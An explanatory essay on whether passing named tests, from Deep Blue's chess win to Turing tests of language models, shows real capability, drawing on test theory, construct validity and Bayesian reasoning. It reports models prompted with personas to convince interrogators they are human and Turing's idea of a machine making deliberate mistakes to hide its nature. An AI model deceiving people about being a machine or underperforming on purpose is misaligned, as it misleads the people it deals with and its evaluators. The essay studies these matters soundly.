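# Does passing a named test show that an AI system has the capability a forecast is about?

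## What it takes to infer a capability from a passed test

Forecasts about artificial intelligence need an event that somebody can check. "Machines will think by 2050" doesn't specify one, so forecasters usually pick a named test, meaning a specified task with a pass mark, and predict when an AI system will pass it. They have used conversation games, pronoun puzzles, school exams, video games and sets of programming problems. Most readers of these forecasts care about a capability, meaning what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Any one test samples only part of that range. Readers therefore have to infer the capability from the passed test, and that inference can be wrong even if a system passes on the predicted day.

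### The chess milestone

Chess is the oldest large example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, supposed that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in the historian Ensmenger's 2011 lecture *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). This was a natural thought, because people who play chess well plan ahead, recognise patterns and judge positions, and a machine that matched them would presumably have to do something similar. From the mid-1960s computer scientists called chess the "drosophila" of their field, after the fruit fly used in genetics. They seem to have meant that a simple, familiar system can yield knowledge about more complex ones (Ensmenger 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

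In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter doubted that any program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could beat everyone might come, but that they would be generally intelligent, as moody as people, and liable to refuse a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built at IBM, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer 2001) reports that it examined 200 million positions a second, against about two for Kasparov. Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that prediction "thoroughly disproved" after an earlier match in 1996, even though Kasparov won it. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* describes a program that had no idea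 of strategy or tactics and could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever stand on a white one. It could only produce the next move, which it did extraordinarily well. Davis expected that a little more speed and tuning would produce a program that could beat anybody.

The win showed that fast search, with sufficient hardware and tuning, is enough to play chess at the world champion's level. It gave almost no evidence that the machine had the wider abilities that strong human players use in chess.

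Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports Hofstadter's later verdict that Deep Blue played very good chess, "so what?", since its play revealed nothing about how people play. Others said much the same within days of the match, but few had said it beforehand, so it is fair to ask whether they were moving the goalposts. That complaint does not apply to Davis's evidence, because anybody could have written down the question about the bishop in 1979 and put it to the winning program. A generally intelligent chess player would have answered it. Davis even thought Hofstadter was right about the deeper matter of abstraction, the subject of his book. Kasparov had relied on abstraction to win in 1996, when he stepped back from the game and worked out where the machine was weak, but Hofstadter was wrong to suppose that nobody could win at chess without it.

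Every forecast of this kind involves judging both when a system will pass the test and what a pass would show. A forecaster can get one right and the other wrong. Drew McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence at Yale, told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) recounts that he had to concede the point within about a year. McDermott was wrong about the date, whereas Hofstadter misjudged what a pass would show, an error that a more accurate date would not have corrected.

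### From a score to a claim

Researchers had a good reason to adopt fixed tests, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the field, later had to find out whether researchers were getting closer to fulfilling promises on that scale. In the late 1980s it settled on concrete problems with public training data and scored each program on examples its builders had not seen. Most modern benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, descend from that arrangement.

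A score of this sort directly supports only a narrow conclusion, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a generalization inference: the system will do about as well on further items from the same source. Even this has conditions. The test data must be independent of the system, so that nobody has trained on them. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. (The authors allow that weaker versions of all three sometimes suffice.) To say anything wider one needs more. Take ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that served for years as the yardstick of computer vision. Someone who reads a rising ImageNet score as progress in image classification must first extrapolate from ImageNet to other classification problems, and then argue that those problems amount to what people mean by image classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general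 form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, I for the inference someone wants to draw, and A for the additional assumptions that would make it valid. In disputes about AI milestones both sides usually accept M(F). They are arguing about A, often without having written it down.

The remedy they borrow from educational testing has four steps, which are easy to apply to Deep Blue. The first is to state the intended inference, in this case that a program able to beat the champion has general intelligence. The second is to state what must be true for the inference to hold, which is roughly that nothing without general intelligence can beat the champion. The third is to collect evidence for and against that condition. Deep Blue's design counts against it, and so does its inability to discuss bishops. The last is to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence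 supports, which is that Deep Blue played chess well enough to win a short match against the best human player. Hofstadter in effect published the first two steps, which makes his prediction much more useful than a vague one.

### Performance and competence

Linguists have long distinguished performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He warned that a gap in performance between people and machines need not reflect a gap in competence, because the two may face different constraints on the task.

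Test theory has a simple way to write this. In classical test theory, a framework from the early twentieth century, an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The theory assumes that the errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability. If so, repeated testing homes in on θ. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that nearly every AI benchmark relies on this model when it reports an average, and that current AI systems break its assumptions. Language models react to rephrasing, distracting details and formatting. Their answers also change with the sampling settings and with whatever text surrounds the question. Jo and Wilson therefore propose something closer to

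φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here s(x) is a shift due to the item's wording, r(h) a shift due to settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and g(c) a shift due to context, such as the standing instructions that precede a question. These shifts are systematic, so running the same test a thousand times with the same wording and settings will not remove them. Benchmark designers typically choose a single wording for each question.

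Elicitation means choosing the prompting, tools and training that bring out a system's best performance. It includes setting up the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. When a system fails, poor elicitation is always a possible explanation. For example, the model may have had the right answer but given it in a format that the scoring program rejected.

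The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it were it to try. "Try" needs careful definition for a system that may have no wishes, but the condition matters because a failed test counts against the capability only if the model was really trying under the test conditions. A badly chosen prompt may leave it doing some other task, such as continuing a document in the style of a confused student. Success must also be reliable, so one success in a hundred attempts falls short of a capability in this sense, even though a referee may have to accept it as a pass.

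A system may pass a test through a shortcut, which is a way of passing without the capability that the test's designers meant to require. For example, the questions and answers might have been in its training data, or the right answers might share some superficial feature that the wrong ones lack. Better elicitation doesn't expose shortcuts, because it is meant to improve a system's performance, and the system already passes.

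Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of models from educational testing that assign a probability to each kind of error. Each question requires certain skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has the required skills still gets the question wrong with probability s, the slip rate. One who lacks them gets it right with probability g, the guess rate, which covers shortcuts as well as luck. The designer must also decide how skills combine. With an AND gate, a test-taker needs every listed skill, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough, because the question can be solved in several ways. In these terms, one could say that Hofstadter thought championship chess could be solved only with general intelligence, when it could also be solved through search.

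### Construct validity and its two standard faults

Psychologists faced these difficulties long before AI researchers did, because they too wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic treatment in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is a quality, such as intelligence or anxiety, that a theory posits and a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test does measure it. Cronbach and Meehl argued that because nobody can compare the score with the quality itself, the evidence has to come from how scores relate to everything else that the theory connects with the quality.

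*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to language models and uses it to review 445 benchmarks. Several of the narrower kinds of validity it lists bear on milestones. Predictive validity is how well scores predict performance outside the test. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with those on other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with scores on tests of different qualities. Deep Blue's chess rating does badly by the first two standards as a measure of general intelligence. It did not predict how Deep Blue would do at any other task, and Deep Blue could not even attempt the most similar test one could devise, easy questions about chess.

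Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, grouped the flaws of tests into two kinds. One is that a test covers too little of the quality it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that benchmark designers often reuse. Candidates sit it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict its performance on similar problems with large numbers, which language models struggled with at the time.

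Messick's other category is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores vary because of something other than the quality being tested. This can make a test too hard. A reasoning benchmark that requires an intricate output format partly tests formatting, and Bean and colleagues advise designers to test that skill separately and allow retries. It can also make a test too easy, when an unrelated strength such as recall is enough to produce the right answers. Poor elicitation and shortcuts therefore both belong to this category, since an irrelevant factor lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second.

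A test may therefore be valid for people and invalid for machines. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view, developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. When a student passes a hard law exam, the examiners rely on much background knowledge about students, for instance that they have not memorised millions of past answers and that someone who can analyse a contract on paper can usually follow a client's account of one. These are type A assumptions, and nobody has to state them for human candidates. For a language model, each is an open empirical question, and the pass mark is the same whether or not the assumption holds.

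### How far a pass should move a forecaster

Bayes' rule turns all this into arithmetic. Write C for "the system has the capability". Then

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose that before the test a forecaster gives a system a 0.2 chance of having the capability, and that capable systems pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 5% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 18 of the 20 capable ones pass, as do 4 of the 80 incapable ones. Since 18 of the 22 systems that pass are capable, a pass raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.82. If incapable systems instead passed half the time, 40 of them would pass along with the 18 capable ones, and the probability after a pass would be only 18/58, or about 0.31.

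The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is if the system has the capability than if it lacks it. This ratio is 18 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The table adds a third case, in which the test is hard to pass by a shortcut but capable systems pass only 40% of the time because of clumsy elicitation.

| Capable systems pass | Incapable systems pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of capability after a pass | Probability of capability after a failure |
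|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Shortcuts make a pass poor evidence of capability, but a failure remains about as strong evidence against it as before. Poor elicitation mostly weakens the evidence from a failure. A system that fails the third test still has a 14% chance of being capable, compared with 3% for one that fails the first. When people dispute a milestone, one side often says the test is too hard because of the prompts and the other says it is too easy because of leaked answers, but both can be right about the same test.

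In these terms, the early writers on chess assumed that incapable systems would pass at a rate of nearly zero. If the rate is exactly zero, a pass makes the capability certain, however unlikely it seemed before. This assumption made Hofstadter's prediction confident but also fragile, since a single incapable system that passed was enough to refute it.

None of these rates is easy to know. A forecaster can estimate how often incapable systems pass by running the test on systems known to lack the capability. But this requires another way to tell which systems lack it, and it can only be done with systems that exist today.

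### When developers aim at the test

The rate at which incapable systems pass a test can also change while the test stays the same, because it depends on which systems people build, and people build systems to pass tests. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers more generally to the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

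Machine learning is unusually vulnerable to this problem. Researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, a norm that Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call the field's "iron rule". Researchers therefore keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it has anything to do with the quality the benchmark was meant to measure.

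Training towards a test makes a pass weaker evidence of the capability. It helps every system pass, but capable systems have less room to improve because they already pass most of the time. If training raises the pass rate from 90% to 99% for capable systems and from 5% to 50% for incapable ones, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the capability from 0.2 to 0.33, rather than to 0.82.

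John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that this had happened to chess. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he complained that the fixation on winning tournaments had come "at scientific cost". He credited the comparison of chess to fruit flies to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who made it in 1965. McCarthy imagined geneticists who had spent the decades since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, he wrote, but mainly they would have very fast flies. He took the amount of computation the chess programs needed, many millions of times what a human player uses, as a measure of how little anyone understood the principles involved.

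However, effort aimed at a test sometimes produces the capability. Schaeffer, who worked on game programs himself, counted games among the most successful results of AI research and credited better algorithms and a better understanding of the problems as well as faster machines. When the effort has this effect, the prior probability should rise too. If it doubles to 0.4 in the example above, a system that passes has a 0.57 chance of being capable. Most of that figure comes from the forecaster's opinion of the training, and the pass adds only 0.17.

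Forecasts add a further difficulty because years can pass between naming a test and passing it. A forecaster has the systems of the day in mind when judging how hard the test would be to pass by a shortcut, but the developers of the system that eventually passes may have had years to aim at the test. Hofstadter wrote eighteen years before Deep Blue's win, so a likelihood ratio that was reasonable when he wrote might no longer have been reasonable when Deep Blue won.

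## Turing's 1950 prediction and the argument over what a pass would show

The Turing test, the best-known named test in the field, also began with chess. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described an experiment that he had already tried in rough form. A weak chess player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following a program's written rules. Turing says the first player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is playing. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reprints the passage. In 1950 Turing published a version that allowed questions on any subject.

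### The game and the forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which from their typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. On the usual reading, the interrogator then has to tell a machine from a person. Turing called the hidden players witnesses.

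Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's place as in the original game between a man and a woman. It sets no fixed percentage or time limit. If men deceived interrogators in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so in 40% too. Applying the criterion therefore requires first playing the original game and counting how often the interrogator is wrong.

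The questions could cover almost any field. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. His imaginary witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains later that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

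Turing makes the forecast several pages after the criterion, where he sets out his own beliefs. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly. He also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

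Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his prediction. He guessed from estimates of the brain's capacity that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years. He hoped for a faster method, and suggested building a simple "child" program and teaching it. He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

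An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, but the paper does not make 30% the pass mark. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said only that the machine's pretence must be "reasonably convincing" to a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. When the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a match with no questions barred, Turing thought it was at least a hundred years away. He seems to have regarded the level he had forecast for 2000 as a step towards such a match.

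Later readers often treated Turing's forecast as the pass mark for his test, which turns a prediction of partial success into a standard for thinking. This is understandable because the test's criterion leaves so much open. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, complains that Turing specified neither the number and qualifications of the observers nor the length and number of the conversations. His forecast supplies most of these details, and using it spares an organiser from running the man–woman game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the duration as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the prediction from the test.

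### A machine that looks up its replies

Philosophers have mostly argued about the strictest form of the test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tried to show that even a flawless performance could not guarantee intelligence. He first strengthened the test by removing the judges, because real judges are gullible and may also mark down an intelligent machine for its odd style. Instead, he supposed that somebody could define a "sensible" reply. He then attacked the claim that anything with the capacity to reply sensibly, whatever anyone types, is intelligent.

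Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. A typist can produce only a finite number of sequences of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team listing every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party talks sense, perhaps by writing down what a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour without giving a poor answer. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team had thought of every clever remark it makes. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, without needing to understand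 the game, by relaying each one's moves to the other.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to build. Block estimated that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a hundred of them would fill an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to defeat such a claim. Pruss (2024) uses similar reasoning to argue that we know without any experiment that some possible machine could pass. A forecaster, however, needs to know what a pass would show about machines that people can build.

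In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted Block's point about logic and then worked out how long a conversation such a machine could get through. He used the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions and accepts a small, calculable chance of error.

The first concerns sampling. Say that a machine has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. An interrogator draws k sequences at random, and the machine handles more than 75% of them sensibly. The chance that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than

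e^(−k/16)

This comes to about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

The second part concerns storage. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and a machine that relies on memory needs an entry for a large share of them. Shieber assumed that one could store a bit in every cell of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale below which an attempt to store anything would create a black hole. The universe would then hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ different texts of n characters, and 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when n is about 670, which is around 140 words or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would run out of storage after some 800 words. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing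 Memorizing Machines* (2014), shortens the estimate by accounting for communication time.

Shieber's argument is stronger on the question of evidence. A pure look-up machine could in theory pass without being capable, but no forecaster will ever meet one. Turing apparently saw this too. According to Proudfoot, Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast suggest the reply that nobody could build a large enough store, and that such a machine would take years to answer anyway.

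But Shieber ruled out only one shortcut. He claimed to have shown that Block's argument fails, and left open whether a different argument might succeed. His calculation also assumes that questions are drawn from the whole range of possible conversations, whereas people meeting a stranger tend to ask about the same few things. Shieber noticed a related problem with demonstrations. If the questioner keeps to topics the program handles well, an onlooker sees an apparent pass but learns nothing about the program's general capacity.

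Block had also mentioned a more practical machine that would combine a modest number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. It would be meant to do only as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who misjudged the date of Deep Blue's win, examined the look-up argument in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014). One of his ground rules was that the table must be exhaustive and must not depend on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule is fair for a philosophical argument, but most of the programs people entered in contests relied on tricks.

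### A pass as evidence

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that a pass should count as good inductive evidence of intelligence. On his view, if a machine does well in one game and badly in the next, the evidence for its intelligence is weaker, which could not happen if a single pass were proof. A forecaster has to treat the test this way anyway. Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a pass is better explained by the machine following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered, in Shieber's summary, that intelligence explains it at least as well. Stalker's objection looks weak because every program that passes follows some procedure. It is more useful to know whether that procedure would also succeed at other tasks.

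Proudfoot objects instead that Turing, in 1948, called intelligence an "emotional concept", which we apply partly because of our own state of mind and training. If so, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on the observer, and Moor's evidence can't establish it as a fact about the machine alone. Proudfoot may well be right about what Turing meant, but this makes little difference to a forecast about capability, because whether a system can draft a contract or find a fault in an engine doesn't depend on the observer.

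In 1985, Daniel Dennett made the most confident case that passing Turing's test is strong evidence of thinking. He saw the test as a quick probe, a short examination that nobody could do well in without a great deal of ability that it does not test directly. He called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defied anyone to improve on it.

Turing's own example makes a good case that a short conversation can test a wide range of knowledge. He imagines an oral examination of a witness who has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison,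 the witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. In a few lines, the witness has had to draw on knowledge of metre, manners, Dickens and what people ordinarily mean. The interrogator also chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, which makes the examination hard to prepare for.

A pass is weaker evidence of intelligence when the candidate has trained for the test. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI designed to track rats across a city. If that AI passed a Turing test, it would very likely be intelligent. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the first machines to pass will be ones designed to pass it. Dennett could answer that no amount of preparation would get a program through an examination like the one about the sonnet. That reply depends on the interrogator asking such questions and noticing poor answers.

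### Human experience and human judges

Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too narrow. He thought only a being that had experienced the world as people do could pass it, because a determined interrogator can ask questions that draw on associations people absorb without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask how plausible "Flugly" would be as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers find it a poor choice, but an intelligent machine with a different history would have no reason to share that reaction.

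The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the charge of chauvinism beside the point, because Turing claimed only that a machine that can converse with us probably has intelligence of our kind, not that every intelligent thing could do so. Turing had similarly granted that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one". The encyclopedia adds that an intelligent machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine.

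This defence upholds the inference from a pass to the capability, but French's argument still matters when a system fails. If highly capable systems fail because they lack a human childhood or won't pretend to have had one, a forecaster who waits for a pass may date the capability much too late. The size of that error again depends on the questions. French had in mind an interrogator who exploits every difference between people and machines, and few interrogators do.

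Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took up this dependence on judges in a 1995 paper that called the test harmful. One of their objections was to its experimental design. Jones and Bergen explain in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that declaring a pass requires confirming a null result, meaning that interrogators cannot tell the two witnesses apart. Inattentive interrogators produce the same result as a good machine.

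A small trial can also make a program that people can usually spot appear indistinguishable from a person. Suppose interrogators can identify a certain program 70% of the time, and the organisers run twenty games. By the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need at least fifteen correct answers to conclude that the interrogators were doing better than chance. They would get fewer than that in about 58% of such trials.

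Organisers can reduce these faults by playing more games and by including, as Jones and Bergen did, a program so weak that competent interrogators ought to catch it. The objection to relying on judges is harder to remove. Interrogators in Turing's game have no answer key, as a school examiner does, so they judge by their own ideas of how people talk. A program can therefore improve its score by exploiting those ideas.

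### How the forecast fared

The first program to show how this works was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1966. In its best-known role it imitated a psychotherapist. Block explains that the program looks for key words and responds to the one it ranks highest, so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers a reply about fathers rather than one about "everybody". It swaps "you" and "I" to turn a statement into a question. It also stores sentences that contain "my" and returns to one of them when it finds no key word. If that fails too, it uses a stock remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

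Block reports that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits. The secretary was not an interrogator in Turing's sense, because nobody had asked her to tell a machine from a person. Wellyanto and colleagues note that ELIZA became a candidate for the Turing test inadvertently, and that Weizenbaum objected. The choice of role still mattered, because a therapist can answer a question with another question and need not know anything about the world. PARRY, a program from the early 1970s, played a paranoid man, from whom one might expect abrupt and suspicious replies. It did face explicit tests of whether people could tell it apart from a patient.

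From 1991 the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, gave an award to the program that the judges found most human. In the first contest each program kept to a single topic. Half the judges took PC Therapist for a person, but its topic was "whimsical conversation", which made it hard to call any reply out of place. In 1994 Shieber argued that the field was so far from a program that could converse decently for five minutes that a yearly prize would reward tricks instead of progress. The transcripts support his criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even unsubtle questions easily exposed the entries in the decade or so before 2000, and their programmers had designed them only to beat the other entries. In about 2000, the date Turing had forecast, no program was near the level he had described.

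In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine who wrote English as a second language. The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick* reports that thirty judges held five-minute text conversations with people and programs in parallel, and that a third of them took Goostman for a human. That 33% counted as a pass only if the 30% in Turing's forecast was read as his criterion. Nobody had measured how often a man deceives interrogators in the original game.

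The result was weak even as a test of the forecast. Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%, so it doesn't establish that an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time. The encyclopedia makes the same criticism of PC Therapist in 1991 and of Cleverbot, which scored higher than Goostman in a 2011 demonstration. Ray Kurzweil, who had bet on a much stricter version of the test, did not accept that Goostman had passed.

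Goostman's persona helped it more than the choice of pass mark did. A judge has to decide whether an odd reply is more likely to come from a program or from the person the witness claims to be. Suppose the program gives a baffling answer half the time and a fluent adult does so one time in twenty. Each baffling answer then favours a program over a person by ten to one, and three of them do so by a thousand to one. Now suppose the judge accepts that the witness, if human, is the boy it claims to be, and expects such a boy to baffle an English adult one time in four. Each baffling answer then favours a program by only two to one, and three of them by eight to one. The odds fall because the judge has excused the program's grammar, ignorance and changes of subject in advance, not because the program has improved.

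Turing's rules allow a witness to decline a question. His imaginary witness, asked for a sonnet, replies that it never could write poetry. But he valued the question-and-answer method because it could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and a child with limited English can plausibly decline questions about most of them. Dennett's quick probe fails here too, because judges learn little from probing a witness who has a good excuse for every gap they find. A fairer contest would have set Goostman against a real 13-year-old learner of English, so that the judges could see how much such a boy knows.

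The 30% threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. When Jones and Bergen ran five-minute games with two witnesses, interrogators chose ELIZA over the real human 23% of the time, nearly sixty years after Weizenbaum wrote it. They chose GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a young introvert who uses slang, 73% of the time. On that evidence, Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. His estimate of the storage needed was further off. Llama 3.1, the other model that did well, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at eight bits each take up more than three thousand times the space he thought the game would need.

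## The experiments in which language models passed a Turing test

In most trials with language models since 2023, an interrogator has talked to one witness and said whether it is a person, which is an easier game than Turing's. The largest trial was an online game called "Human or Not?", with two-minute chats and about 1.5 million players. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that players correctly identified the game's language models 60% of the time. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, cited in their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time when the models had a persona to play.

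Scores like these depend partly on how readily an interrogator calls anyone human. An interrogator who expects to meet mostly people will call nearly every witness human, including the machines. Turing's three-party game removes this bias because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and can compare the two. Models did much worse in early three-party trials. Temtsin and colleagues describe a set of ten seven-minute games in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine nine times.

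### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen tested newer models in the three-party game. Their players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to both witnesses on a split screen, in messages of at most 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. Players were not told between rounds whether a verdict had been right. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

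The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and ELIZA, a program from 1966. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because it would have won about half its games if they had been guessing. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, with the number of games in brackets.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
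|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% |

ELIZA won well under half its games in both groups, so the interrogators could tell a weak program from a person. GPT-4.5 with a persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, which is stronger evidence than the usual pass, where interrogators merely fail to beat chance.

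Llama passed in the usual sense, which is that its rate could not be statistically distinguished from 50%. It scored 45% among students, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. By the same rule, GPT-4.5 without a persona passed among Prolific workers at 42%, because 76 games are too few to distinguish 42% from 50%.

All six machine witnesses did worse against students, and Llama with a persona did worse by nearly 20 points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students have more in common with one another, such as current slang and places to have lunch on campus, and can ask about it. But students did better than Prolific workers did with all but one of the lines of questioning the researchers coded, so shared knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. The age of the human witnesses may also have mattered. Prolific workers were 39 on average, and they were competing with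 a machine that posed as a nineteen-year-old. If an interrogator expects a machine to write formally, a middle-aged person who writes in full sentences is more likely to be taken for one. Nothing the researchers asked players about themselves predicted accuracy in both groups, including their age, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots.

### What the persona prompt changed

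Even the plain prompt gave the model useful information. It stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions that human players saw, a description of the screen, recent news, and facts that any participant would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and kept the combinations that did best. They then registered their hypotheses and ran new games, so the selection doesn't inflate the 73%, but the figure still describes the best of many variants.

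Adding the character raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. Each model had the same knowledge and the same ability to follow an argument in both conditions. A measure of general capability should not double because the prompt describes an introvert. GPT-4o and ELIZA also scored about the same, although GPT-4o could write programs and summarise documents and ELIZA could do neither.

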